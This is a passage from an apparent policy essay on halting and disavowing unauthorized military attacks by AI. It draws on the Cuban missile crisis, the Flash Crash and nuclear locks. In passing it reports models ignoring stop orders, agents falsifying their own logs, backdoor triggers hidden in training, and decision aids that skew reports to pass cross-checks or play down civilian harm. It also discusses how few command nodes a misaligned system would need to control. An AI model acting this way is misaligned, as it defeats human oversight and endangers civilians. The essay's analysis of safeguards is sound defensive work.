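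The formula also assumes that the attack rate, r, is steady. If a rival's automated systems respond and provoke further attacks, r may grow. If r started at 42 targets an hour and doubled every ten minutes, the system would attack about 70 targets in half an hour instead of 21. The number of weapons ready to fire sets an upper limit.

### Automation bias

The best time to stop an attack is before the first shot. Armed forces rely on human approval for this, and approval takes time. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes exercises in which the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven with a targeting cell of about 20 people. The cell matched the performance of one of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

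If 20 people did nothing but review targets, one of them could spend 29 minutes on each target at 42 targets an hour, just under 6 minutes at 5,000 a day, and 72 seconds at 1,000 an hour. Under American doctrine, that time has to cover positive identification of the target, an estimate of the harm to civilians and a legal review. Central Command surely has more than 20 people on this work, but adding staff gives up part of the saving that made the software attractive.

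People also tend to trust an automated system's output too much and overlook signs that it is wrong, which is called automation bias. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), one officer described approving Maven's detections as "Accept. Accept. Accept." In Gaza, Israel's Lavender system flagged some 37,000 people as suspected militants. According to an investigation that Kane and Chaudhry cite, reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each person, although officers put the system's error rate at 10 percent. Israel's military partly disputes the investigation's findings. Defense One (2026) describes research at Wharton in which people relied on a language model's judgment even when they knew it was wrong.

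A reviewer who defers to the machine makes the same mistakes as the machine, so the review adds little. More time alone would not fix this. An officer with half an hour per target may still press "Accept" after ten seconds if the last 500 recommendations looked fine.

### The Chinese ship

This kind of trust may have brought the United States close to a clash with China during the war with Iran. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported the incident for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. An intelligence report that circulated in the spring described a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying components for a nuclear weapons program, and the military planned to intercept it. Armed personnel were preparing to board and military planes were already in the air, according to passages in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military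 Start a War* (2026). Just before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and found that a special operations analyst had written it with the help of AI, and that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) noted that CNN relied on four anonymous sources and that Central Command did not immediately comment. CNN could not learn what the ship was really carrying, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*.

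In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, Keating (2026) calls the episode a textbook case of automation bias, but adds that it is unclear from CNN's account how the analyst used the chatbot and how officials found the error. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who runs a wargaming program at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that there were always bad intelligence officers who did not question their data. She thinks AI makes it easier for them to be confident and harder to see where the data came from.

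The chatbot was wrong and people believed it. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that it was pursuing an aim of its own, so this was an error rather than misalignment. The boarding would not have been an unauthorized attack either, assuming the usual commanders had ordered it. Washington could have apologized to Beijing for a mistake, but it could not honestly have said that its forces acted without orders.

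Comparing a report with another source can expose an honest error, but a misaligned system might shape its reports to survive that comparison. CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) warns that AI might selectively feed analysts information that confirms what they already think about an enemy. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, lists automation bias and misalignment as separate failures of the software that advises commanders. Its examples of misalignment include a system that learns to prefer easily confirmed targets to important ones, and one that plays down civilian harm because its operators would rather not hear about it. An analyst prone to automation bias would have trouble noticing either.

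Officials caught the mistake while people and aircraft were still getting into position. If the same false identification had gone straight to an automated weapon within range, officials might have had no time to catch it.

### The Flash Crash of May 6, 2010

Financial markets have already had to stop automated systems that were reacting to one another faster than people could follow. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, by the staffs of the two US agencies that regulate securities and futures. It traces the crash to a market in futures contracts on the S&P 500 stock index:

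- At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund firm started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.
- Between 2:41 and 2:44, the price fell about 3 percent. High-speed trading programs that had bought some of the contracts were now selling them too.
- In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, the high-speed programs traded more than 27,000 contracts, largely passing them back and forth, while adding only about 200 to their holdings. The price fell another 1.7 percent.
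- At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to recover.

This could happen without any program having a harmful goal. The fund's program treated high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales, but much of that volume came from other programs reselling the same contracts. Regulators later found that a London trader, Navinder Sarao, had placed fake orders, which they said contributed to the crash. Economists still argue about how much each cause mattered.

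The pause in futures trading did not stop individual shares from falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, there were more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled these trades. A military stand-down could have the same gap if it halted drones but not related cyber operations.

Five seconds is too short for people to confer. The pause worked by interrupting the loop. This was possible because the exchange had written the rule beforehand and let a machine apply it, so detection, decision and transmission together took almost no time.

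Rivals at war would find this kind of pause hard to copy. One exchange handled all trading in those contracts and could stop everyone at once, so no trader lost ground by stopping. Warring states have no such body to stop both sides, and the side that pauses alone may be exposed. They also can't undo a missile strike the way trades can be cancelled the next morning.

Either side could still put a similar safeguard on its own weapons, such as a short automatic pause when they fire faster than a set rate. If the rival's systems only respond to attacks, one side's pause may be enough to end an exchange. If they attack during the pause, it could make matters worse. An enemy might also learn to trigger the pause with decoys just before a real attack. Most forces could tolerate a five-second pause in drone strikes, but perhaps not in air defense. Pausing both sides at once would require an agreement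 in advance.

### RAND's wargame on thinking machines

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes a wargame that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, used to explore how the speed of automated systems might affect a military crisis. The game was set in East Asia in a near future in which AI and autonomous weapons were widespread. People represented the countries involved and could set their forces to different levels of autonomy.

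The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also gave their machines more autonomy to signal resolve. The game suggested that crewed forces might deter better than uncrewed ones, because a government that puts its own people at risk shows that it cares about the outcome.

This was one exploratory game, played before large language models were used in military planning, and the autonomous systems existed only in its scenario and rules. It can't show how likely such escalation is. The use of autonomy to signal resolve is still worth worrying about, because the delay formula explains why the signal is credible. A government that hands decisions to its machines gives up time in which it could have stopped them.

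### Ships are slow, malware is not

A skeptic could say that this exaggerates the speed of war. AI may choose a target in seconds, but a ship sailing at 25 knots still needs 20 hours to cover 500 nautical miles, and troops need trucks, fuel and roads. The Iran campaign supports this objection. Al-Monitor (2026) cites a CSIS estimate that American strikes had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks, a tenth or less of what Maven could reportedly process. Aircraft, munitions or the supply of worthwhile targets presumably limited the rate of strikes. At that rate, 6 to 10 targets would be hit during a half-hour delay.

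The time forces take to travel gives leaders a chance to change their minds, as long as those forces still take orders. Leaders can turn a ship around or call back a bomber, but they can't call back a ballistic missile. Suppose a misaligned system launches 42 cruise missiles an hour, each an hour from its target, and a halt to the launches takes effect after 30 minutes. By then 21 missiles are in the air and none has landed. Operators may save all 21 targets if they can divert the missiles in flight, as they can with some newer types; otherwise all 21 will arrive. If each flight took ten minutes, about 14 missiles would land before even a perfect recall could take effect.

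The objection is weakest for malware that copies itself. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that the number of computers infected by Slammer in January 2003 initially doubled every 8.5 seconds. The worm reached more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, so a response that took half an hour would have come 20 minutes too late. In 2017 the Russian worm NotPetya spread beyond its Ukrainian targets and did about $10 billion of damage, according to CNAS. Neither worm needed AI. Other cyber operations are much slower, because breaking into a well-defended network can take days or weeks. The Hugging Face attack lasted about three days, but the extra time did not help OpenAI, which had not yet noticed the attack.

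Air defense leaves little time for a different reason. An incoming missile may be minutes or seconds away, so a crew that waits for certainty may lose its chance to fire. The Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft over Iraq in 2003 ran in a largely automatic mode, which had led their operators to trust them. A Pentagon advisory panel later found that operators had no way to question the sensor data when the system's assumptions failed. The US military effectively took the Patriot offline for the rest of the invasion only after the second shootdown, ten days after the first. That was slow for such an obvious failure, but a stand-down would have left troops exposed to the missiles Iraq was firing at the time.

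Once a swarm has taken off, an order to halt may never reach it. Enemy jamming may cut off contact, and drones with terminal guidance can continue without a pilot. Many small attack drones fly for less than half an hour, so a staff that needed the full 30 minutes would finish after the attack was over. It could still stop the next launch, and the number of drones already in the air would limit the damage from the first.

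### George's pauses at machine speed

Kennedy's blockade could provide the pauses George wanted because ships take days to cross an ocean. But if a rival's leaders need six hours to meet, check the facts and reply, a force that kept striking 42 targets an hour would hit about 250 more in that time.

Even if a halt stops 99 percent of the force, the remaining 1 percent would still hit about 2.5 targets in six hours on average. If those strikes came at random, the chance of no strikes in six hours would be about 8 percent. A 1 percent failure rate is not especially pessimistic, since the models that Biyani and colleagues tested ignored orders to stop about that often or more. Cutting the power would work better, but only on the systems operators can reach.

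George's requirement therefore remains practical between the stages of a campaign, when commanders can halt everything and the rival can see that they have done so, but not once automated systems are exchanging fire. A pause as short as a five-second trading halt would fail George's test because it gives nobody time to reflect, but it may be the only kind that fits into such an exchange. It would be used to stop the firing long enough for leaders to arrange a longer pause.

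Commanders could also order that a system's authority to attack lapse at set intervals, for example every ten minutes, unless an officer renews it. A system striking 42 targets an hour could then hit at most 7 without renewal, even if nobody had noticed anything wrong. This would offer little protection if the system could attack without valid authority, or if the officer renewed that authority as automatically as others have pressed "Accept".

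## Persuading a rival that an attack was not ordered

Even if a government quickly halts an unauthorized attack, its rival has already suffered some damage and has to decide how to respond. That decision depends largely on whether the rival's leaders think the government ordered the attack. American leaders faced this question in October 1962, and most of those who offered an answer were wrong.

### The U-2 over Cuba

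On the morning of October 27, Major Rudolf Anderson of the US Air Force spent more than an hour over Cuba in a U-2, photographing Soviet missile sites. The Soviet troops had been up all night expecting an American attack. At about 8 a.m. their commander, General Issa Pliyev, ordered them to fire only if directly attacked. Pliyev, who had kidney disease, then went to rest.

In *Dragon Lady Down* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2021), the historian Serhii Plokhy reconstructed what happened next from Soviet officers' recollections. Air-defense officers pressed for permission to fire. The general on duty, Stepan Grechko, knew that Pliyev had forbidden anyone to shoot at American planes without his direct order, and he could not reach Pliyev. But he expected the photographs to be in Washington within hours, so he decided to shoot. Another general, Leonid Garbuz, agreed. "I guess we'll both answer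 for it," Grechko told him. Two missiles brought down the plane and killed Anderson. Grechko was a rogue commander, though hardly a mutineer, since air defense was his job and the plane was about to leave.

Washington had prepared for the loss of a U-2. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of meeting of the Executive Committee of the National Security Council* records that on October 23 eight aircraft were on alert to destroy missile sites within two hours, and that Kennedy kept the decision to retaliate for himself.

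News of the U-2 shooting reached Kennedy's advisers during their meeting on the afternoon of October 27. In a private letter the night before, Khrushchev had seemed ready to settle, but that morning he had raised his demands in a public one. Kennedy asked how the shooting fitted with the first letter, and his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, said he did not know. One adviser reasoned that an undisciplined Cuban gun crew might open fire on its own, but that a Soviet missile crew would not do so by accident. Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, had said earlier that nobody could conclude anything from ground fire at a plane. After the news, he treated the shooting and the tougher letter as one change of policy, saying, "They've upped the price, and they've upped the action."

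Thompson did consider that colleagues might have overruled Khrushchev. Vice President Lyndon Johnson came closer to the truth when he worried that flares from planned night flights might provoke "some crazy Russian captain" into pulling a trigger, though he meant the next flight, not the one that morning.

General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted to bomb the missile site the next day, according to the JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Eighth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962). In *Thirteen Days* (1969), the president's brother, Robert Kennedy, recalled almost unanimous support for attacking the sites, but said the president resisted. "It isn't the first step that concerns me," the president said, but the fourth and fifth. The discussion on the recording of the meeting is calmer than the one in the memoir. The advisers discussed the plane for a few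 minutes, and the president soon returned to the American missiles in Turkey, which he was thinking of trading for the Soviet ones in Cuba.

By that evening President Kennedy had agreed to strike the missile sites if the Soviets fired again. He held back a draft message to Khrushchev about the plane, according to the JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Ninth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962), so he never asked Khrushchev directly whether he had ordered the attack. Robert Kennedy raised it with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and warned that the Americans would have to shoot back. Dobrynin, who presumably knew nothing about Grechko, replied by asking what right American planes had to be there, according to *Dobrynin's Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry* (1962). A rival could easily have taken that reply for an admission.

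Khrushchev received a written report, *Memorandum from S. P. Ivanov and R. Malinovsky to N. S. Khrushchev* (1962), the next morning, about 16 hours after the attack. The report named the regiment that had fired and explained why, but didn't identify who had given the order. An aide remembered Khrushchev as seriously alarmed that a middle-ranking commander had done it. Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles that day.

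Malinovsky (1962) mildly rebuked Pliyev rather than Grechko in *Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV* (Pliyev's code name): "We believe that you were too hasty." In a further order that evening, Malinovsky (1962) kept Soviet fighters on the ground and referred to an existing ban on firing the S-75, the type of missile that had hit the U-2. As far as the documents show, Moscow punished nobody.

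The attack may even have helped to end the crisis. The CWIHP Bulletin (2024), a journal of Cold War history, attributes both leaders' retreat to a shared sense that events were getting out of control. Plokhy makes a similar case for Khrushchev, who was also worried about American nuclear forces on high alert. But disavowal played no part in the outcome. Kennedy did not retaliate because he feared what a strike would lead to and wanted a deal, and he would probably have done the same if he had been sure that Khrushchev ordered the attack.

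### Why a large attack looks deliberate

The advisers made a common mistake. The political scientist Robert Jervis proposed in 1968 that leaders tend to see others' behavior as "more centralized, disciplined, and coordinated than it is". They know how muddled their own government is but see only what other governments end up doing. In the late 1880s, American and German agents in Samoa provoked each other while their governments were trying to settle the dispute. Each government assumed that its own agents were following instructions and that the other side's conduct was official policy.

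When attacks appear coordinated, rivals are more likely to suspect that they were ordered. American planes flying low over Cuba also met ground fire on October 27, and Kennedy said this was what troubled him about the U-2. Together, the two shootings looked like a deliberate decision. But the ground fire probably came from Cuban batteries, and Grechko had his own reasons for firing on the U-2. Everyone on the island was reacting to the same flights and the same fear of invasion.

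Leaders were usually right to doubt a rival's claim that an attack was not ordered. One missile battery might fire in defiance of orders, but if a dozen fired at once, a common order would be a likelier explanation than a dozen officers disobeying together. That inference is weaker for a force that runs on copies of one AI model, because the copies share the same faults and can fail together without an order.

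An attack that hits many sites at once is weaker evidence of an order if a shared AI model, and not just a human rogue, could have launched it without authorization. Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, shows how much weaker. Suppose a rival's leaders think that 20 percent of attacks are unauthorized and that half of ordered attacks hit many sites. Out of 1,000 attacks, 800 would be ordered, and 400 of those would hit many sites. If human rogues hit many sites in only 1 percent of unauthorized attacks, or 2 of the remaining 200, the chance that a many-site attack was unauthorized is 2 in 402, or about 0.5 percent. If a shared model hits many sites in 40 percent of unauthorized attacks, or 80 of the 200, the chance is 80 in 480, or about 17 percent.

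| | Human rogues | Shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized attacks that hit many sites | 1% | 40% |
| Chance the attack was unauthorized, before seeing its size | 20% | 20% |
| After an attack on many sites | 0.5% | 17% |
| After a smaller attack | 33% | 23% |

An attack on many sites is nearly conclusive evidence of an order if the suspected rogues are human, but the size of the attack is little evidence either way if they are copies of the same AI model.

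A 17 percent chance that an attack was unauthorized can be enough to justify waiting. Suppose that retaliating for an unauthorized attack, and so starting a needless war, is nine times as bad as leaving an ordered attack unanswered. If p is the chance that the attack was unauthorized, waiting is better when 9p is greater than 1 − p, which means p is above 10 percent. On these numbers, a rival should wait after a large attack by a shared model and retaliate after the same attack by human forces.

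All of these figures are assumptions, and the 40 percent is the least certain. It also helps persuade a rival only if the rival knows that the attacking force runs on one model. Leaders who still have Soviet missile crews in mind will assume something like 1 percent and conclude that the attack was ordered. A government that wants rivals to believe it after an accident therefore has a reason to tell them in peacetime how much its forces have in common. Its generals would strongly object, because this also shows an enemy where one fault could disable the whole force.

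### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

Mistaking the source of an attack can lead a government to fight the country whose help it needs. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times over two months starting in spring 2025. In each two-hour run, 11 to 14 people played senior members of the US National Security Council and advised the president.

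In the first turn, a cyberattack on autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks were under way around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack, were spreading through systems worldwide and had begun taking over factories. The agents did not communicate, and nobody knew what their goals were.

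The players' preferred response depended on the culprit. If it was China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to act first in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If it was a terrorist group, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the agents spread further. Players saw these responses as incompatible, because the United States could hardly mobilize against China while asking for its close cooperation.

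Players described some measures as no-regret options because they made sense whoever was responsible for the attack. These included strengthening the defenses of military communications and critical infrastructure, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralize dangerous robots and drones. But players also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them toward more aggressive action, which makes it harder to wait for better attribution.

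The four runs involved about 50 participants, roughly two-thirds of them analysts from RAND and other research organizations. Only the last run was played entirely by current or former officials. The scenario also left out the hardest problem for disavowal, which is deciding whether to believe a rival, because players learned the culprit from their own government's briefing and the agents were not part of any state's forces. If China's own military AI had attacked and Beijing had said that nobody ordered it, players would have needed to deter China and cooperate with it in the same week.

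### Why "the AI did it" is a cheap excuse

A state that did order an attack can also blame its AI. Governments could always blame an officer, but they then had to punish him or explain why they had not. The officer could also talk about it later, as Garbuz did about the U-2 decades afterward, and might contradict the government's account. A model's owner controls who may question it and can delete it without a trial. The excuse is also plausible, because it is well known that models sometimes do things nobody asked for.

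A government could truthfully deny ordering an attack that it had hoped for. It could put an AI system with loose instructions on a disputed border, wait for it to open fire and keep whatever the attack gained. No record would contain an order to attack. A cynical government could try to benefit from looking reckless, as some models did in Payne's games.

If every government that ordered an attack then blamed its AI, the excuse would be no evidence of innocence. Governments whose systems really had acted without orders would suffer most, because once a false excuse had been exposed, rivals would have good reason to doubt a true one.

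### What makes a disavowal credible

A state's disavowal of an attack is credible when the state also does something it would be unlikely to do if it had ordered the attack. Punishing an officer is the traditional example. In December 1937, Japanese aircraft sank an American gunboat, the *Panay*, on the Yangtze River. Tokyo apologized, recalled the admiral in charge of the aircraft and paid about $2.2 million. Many Americans doubted that the pilots could have missed the ship's flags in good weather, but Washington accepted the settlement. Punishing a man for following orders would have harmed Tokyo, because other officers would have learned that they could be punished for obeying.

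Deleting a model is much less persuasive than punishing a commander, because it won't make other models less willing to carry out secret orders and the government can keep a copy of the deleted one.

A stand-down is more convincing because a state planning further attacks has to give them up, at least for a while. Halting its force also leaves an innocent state exposed, sometimes badly. The rival can partly verify a stand-down without anyone's permission by watching whether drones stay on the ground and radars stop transmitting. In 1962 American intelligence noticed a change of this kind within two days. The JFK Library's *Summary Record of the 11th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962) mentions evidence that all Cuban forces had orders not to fire at American planes unless fired upon.

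If a state disavows an attack by a shared model but does not stand down the rest of the force that the model controls, it may make things worse. If the rival's leaders believe the disavowal, they know that every copy of the model may have the same fault and that its owner did not foresee the first attack. They might reasonably decide to destroy the rest of the force before it fails too. When Grechko fired without permission, by contrast, there was little reason to think that every other Soviet general was about to do the same.

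Compensation is weaker evidence because it costs a guilty state as much as an innocent one. A government that gained an advantage worth $500 million by destroying a radar would gladly pay $200 million in compensation. Payment is convincing only when it exceeds the gain or comes with a humiliating admission.

The table applies Bayes' rule again, starting from the two beliefs a rival might hold after an attack on many sites. The percentages in the second and third columns are invented, but they show why some gestures are more persuasive than others.

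| What the accused state does | Likelihood if the attack was unauthorized | Likelihood if leaders ordered it | Belief rises from 17% to | Belief rises from 0.5% to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denies ordering it | 100% | 90% | 18% | 0.6% |
| Promptly pays compensation | 50% | 20% | 33% | 1.2% |
| Shares logs that survive inspection | 30% | 3% | 67% | 5% |
| Visibly stands down its force | 60% | 5% | 71% | 6% |
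| Shares logs and stands down | 18% | 0.15% | 96% | 38% |

The last row assumes that the two gestures are independent, which overstates how persuasive they are together, because a government willing to fake one is probably willing to fake the other. Even so, a government with AI forces could persuade its rival in circumstances where a government with human forces would have little hope, because the rival starts out less certain that someone ordered the attack.

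A disavowal can fail even when it is true. After the Mukden incident, the Japanese government assured other countries that it wanted to limit the fighting, and many of its ministers meant it. The American secretary of state, Henry Stimson, at first held back to help them against the army. But the army kept advancing, and in October 1931 it bombed Jinzhou. By then the ministers' sincerity was of little use to Stimson, because they could not stop the attacks. A government that cannot halt its own AI would be in the same position.

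Kennedy handled the other U-2 incident of October 27 rather well. An American pilot on a flight to the North Pole had strayed over Soviet territory, and Soviet fighters had taken off to intercept him. Kennedy at first decided to say nothing unless the Soviets made the incident public. When Khrushchev complained the next day, Kennedy expressed regret, explained the navigational error and added that the pilot had called for help on an open radio channel, which the Soviets could have heard. A mistake by one unarmed plane is much easier to explain than an attack, but the incident shows the value of offering evidence that the other side can check against its own.

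### Are machines easier to clear than men?

Defenders of military AI can argue that machines leave better evidence than officers do. Plokhy had to rely partly on elderly witnesses' memories of a stressful morning, whereas an AI system can record every instruction, sensor reading and action with the exact time. Investigators can also rerun the incident with another copy of the model, which was impossible with Grechko. Järviniemi and colleagues did this in simulation.

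A state can also make its logs hard to alter without detection. Every hour, it could send its rival a hash of the latest log, a short string of characters calculated from the file. The rival could not read the log from the hash, but almost any later change to the log would change the hash. After an attack, the state would hand over the logs for the relevant hours, and the rival would recalculate their hashes and compare them with the ones it had received.

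This procedure proves only that nobody has altered the file since the state sent the hash. The file may have been false or incomplete from the start. A minister who wanted a deniable attack could give the order in person and leave no record of it. The system might also have falsified its own records, as some agents did in the attack on Hugging Face.

A government could also hide the order in the training, much as Anthropic researchers hid triggers in their experimental models. It could train a system to attack after some innocent-looking event and then arrange for the event to happen. Every log would be genuine, and a rerun would reproduce the attack, but neither would show that anyone had planned it. The rival would need the training data and a good deal of luck to find out. This is a serious objection to the claim that machines are easier to clear than officers, because an officer who has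 received a secret order at least knows about it and may confess.

Genuine records can also be ambiguous. If Moscow had opened its files to Washington in October 1962, the Americans would have found Pliyev's order to fire only if attacked. They would also have found his telegram of the previous evening, which Khrushchev approved, saying that his forces would use all available air defenses if American aircraft struck their sites. A suspicious reader could have taken that as permission. A log showing that an AI system acted within broad standing orders would be just as ambiguous.

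States will have good reasons to keep their logs secret. The logs could reveal what sensors can see, how the system chooses targets and which orders govern it. A rerun would show an enemy how to make the system attack again. The company that built the model may also object. A rival should therefore treat a refusal as only weak evidence of guilt. On the figures assumed above, an innocent state shares its logs 30 percent of the time and a guilty one 3 percent, so a refusal would lower the rival's belief that the attack was not ordered only from 17 to about 13 percent.

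Governments have found ways to investigate such incidents without trusting each other. In October 1904 the Russian fleet, on its way to fight Japan, fired on British fishing boats in the North Sea after mistaking them for Japanese torpedo boats. Britain prepared for war. Russia agreed to an inquiry by five admirals, from Britain, Russia, France, the United States and Austria-Hungary, and left officers behind to testify. The admirals found that there had been no torpedo boats, and Russia paid £66,000. A similar panel of engineers could examine an AI system's logs in a secure room and publish only its conclusion. However, the admirals' inquiry lasted until the following February. A rival deciding within hours whether to retaliate would need some reason to wait for the panel's conclusion, such as a stand-down by the attacker's forces.

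A government can probably disprove a simple charge, such as that an operator sent a particular command at a particular time, more easily when the attacker was a machine than when it was a human commander. It is harder to show that the machine was not built to attack. Governments have this advantage only if they agreed before the attack on what to record and how to check it.

### Responsibility without an order

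Under international law, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do even when they disobey. Article 7 of the Articles on State Responsibility, which the United Nations' International Law Commission completed in 2001, is the standard statement of this rule. It covers state organs acting in their official capacity, even if they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. International courts treat much of the articles' content as binding custom, although the articles are not a treaty.

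A state can be held responsible for its soldiers' acts even if nobody ordered them. During the Mexican Revolution, two officers demanded money from a Frenchman, Jean-Baptiste Caire, and shot him when he did not pay. Nobody had ordered the killing, but in 1929 a French-Mexican commission held Mexico responsible because the officers had acted as officers and used the means their position gave them. In 2005 the International Court of Justice held Uganda responsible for its soldiers' conduct in the Congo, whether or not they had exceeded their authority.

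The articles do not mention AI. A weapon is not a state organ, but most lawyers would attribute its actions to the forces that deployed it, so the result is the same. The state would have to stop the attack, make full reparation and, where appropriate, give assurances that it will not happen again.

A government might plead force majeure, arguing that an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond its control made it impossible to comply. But the defense fails if the government's own conduct caused the situation or if it had accepted the risk. Hegseth's January memorandum accepted the risks of "imperfect alignment", which would weaken an American plea.

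A state that disavows an attack therefore admits liability but denies intent. The denial still matters a great deal, because the victim will respond differently to a neighbor that owes it money than to one that has started a war. The UN Charter permits force in self-defense against an armed attack, but the force must be necessary and proportionate, and most lawyers reject armed reprisals meant only as punishment. Lawyers disagree about whether an attack that no leader intended counts as an armed attack. The victim's case for destroying the weapons is much stronger if they are still firing than if they have stopped.

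### Should the victim retaliate anyway?

Some strategists would use force to hold the owner of a rogue system to account. The owner chose the model, decided how much to test it and connected it to weapons. The victim could see none of this and could do little to prevent the attack. If rivals excuse every attack that nobody ordered, governments have less reason to be careful with these systems and more reason to claim falsely that they did not order an attack.

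Suppose thorough testing costs a government 5 units and lowers the chance of an unauthorized attack from 10 percent to 2 percent. Testing is worthwhile if the penalty for an attack is greater than 5/0.08, or 62.5 units. If rivals let half of all such attacks go unpunished, the penalty has to be twice as large. On this view, rivals known for accepting apologies make unauthorized attacks more likely, because they weaken the government's incentive to test.

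However, the calculation depends on what the government believes about its own system. If its leaders think testing would lower the risk only from 1 percent to 0.2 percent, the penalty would have to exceed 625. Governments that lose control of an AI are likely to be the ones that underestimated the risk, so threats would have influenced them least. They may also be in a hurry. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that racing to build AI that matches humans at every intellectual task means giving up some safety for speed. It favors cooperation, perhaps with "carefully crafted deterrence measures". A government that fears losing such a race may regard a rival's retaliation as the smaller danger.

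Retaliation can also widen the war in ways specific to AI. Bombs might kill the operators or destroy the communications they need to halt the system. If the system is programmed to return fire, the retaliation sets off a second attack that nobody ordered. A government that had stood its forces down would probably reactivate them. And if admitting a loss of control brings an attack, the next government to lose control will conceal it for as long as it can, even though a prompt warning could give its rival time to take cover.

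Compensation preserves most of the incentive to take care without these dangers. It should be large and due whether or not anyone ordered the attack, so that the owner saves no money by claiming that nobody did. It is hard to enforce, because a powerful state can refuse to pay. Rivals could then impose sanctions or seize assets, which would be slow but would not start an exchange of fire.

Force is easiest to justify against the system itself while it is still attacking. Kennedy's policy on October 27 came close to this. He did not retaliate for one attack but was ready to strike the missile sites after another, and his brother's warning to Dobrynin gave Moscow a reason and time to regain control. The policy would have to change for machines, because a shared model could attack again within seconds. A victim could instead demand a visible stand-down within a few hours and, in the meantime,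 strike only the systems still firing. This ultimatum would carry the usual risks, but the rival could comply without giving up territory or admitting that it meant any harm.

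## Locks, divided authority and limits on what one system can reach

Governments have worked harder to prevent unauthorized attacks with nuclear weapons than with any other weapon. Engineers call this task the always/never problem. According to the US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, an American nuclear weapon must explode on its target whenever the president orders its use, and must not explode otherwise.

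Keeping weapons ready for use conflicts with preventing accidental launches. The Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* points out that weapons ready to launch at a moment's notice are more likely to go off by mistake, while heavily safeguarded weapons are easier for an enemy to destroy or disable in a crisis.

### From a sentry with a carbine to a coded lock

In 1960 a congressional delegation toured NATO bases in Europe with Harold Agnew, a physicist from Los Alamos. On one runway they found an allied fighter loaded with American nuclear weapons, an allied pilot in the cockpit and one 18-year-old American sentry with a carbine. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if he tried to take off without permission, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

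According to the National Security Archive, President Kennedy stopped sending nuclear weapons to allies until there were plans to fit them with locks. Officials feared that an ally might seize a weapon, or that someone might make "a psychotic attempt to fire one". Sandia National Laboratories' *Always/Never* describes these locks, called permissive action links (PALs), as a way to strengthen presidential control. A PAL is a coded switch inside the weapon that blocks the circuits needed to arm it until someone enters the right code. In later models, too many wrong codes or an attempt to bypass the switch disables the weapon.

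A permissive action link (PAL) keeps a thief, an ally or a rogue commander from using a nuclear weapon unless they have the code. Troops must also check an order against secret codes to confirm that it came from the president or a lawful successor. This check exposes an impostor, but it does not stop a president who is acting on a false warning. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that AI in ordinary intelligence systems could shape what leaders believe in a nuclear crisis without their knowing it.

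The two-person rule covers people who work with the weapons. It requires at least two certified people to be present, and under US Air Force rules each must be able to spot a wrong act promptly. According to The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*, the two launch keys in missile silos are too far apart for one person to turn both in time. The rule stops one person from acting alone, but not two who agree to act together.

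The Pentagon also separates knowledge of how to defeat a nuclear weapon's controls from access to the weapon. Its *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) bars people cleared for that information from two-person teams that could get access to a weapon. This separation would be hard to apply to a general-purpose AI model that helped to maintain a weapon, plan its use and fire it.

Even with locks, the military still had to trust people. The armed forces still screen everyone who handles nuclear weapons. For decades, the US Navy's submarines carried nuclear weapons without coded locks (PALs), partly because a code might not reach a submerged boat. The Navy relied instead on procedures that involved much of the crew.

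### What disappears with human subordinates

Torges, writing for the research group Forethought in October 2026, wants to adapt these safeguards to military AI. An order such as "take and hold this island" passes down through several headquarters, and each breaks it into smaller orders. At every level, someone can question the order, carry it out slowly or refuse it if it is plainly unlawful, so a corrupted order can be stopped partway down.

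Automation removes these people from the bottom up. In the US Air Force's plans for drone "wingmen", one crewed aircraft directs several drones. A lead drone could then take over dividing up the targets, and other machines could direct the lead drones, until the only human left was at the top. Torges argues that the danger grows well before that point, because it depends on how few nodes (people or machines that pass on orders) control a decisive share of the force. A hacker, an insider planning a coup or a misaligned system that gained control of those few nodes would control most of the army.

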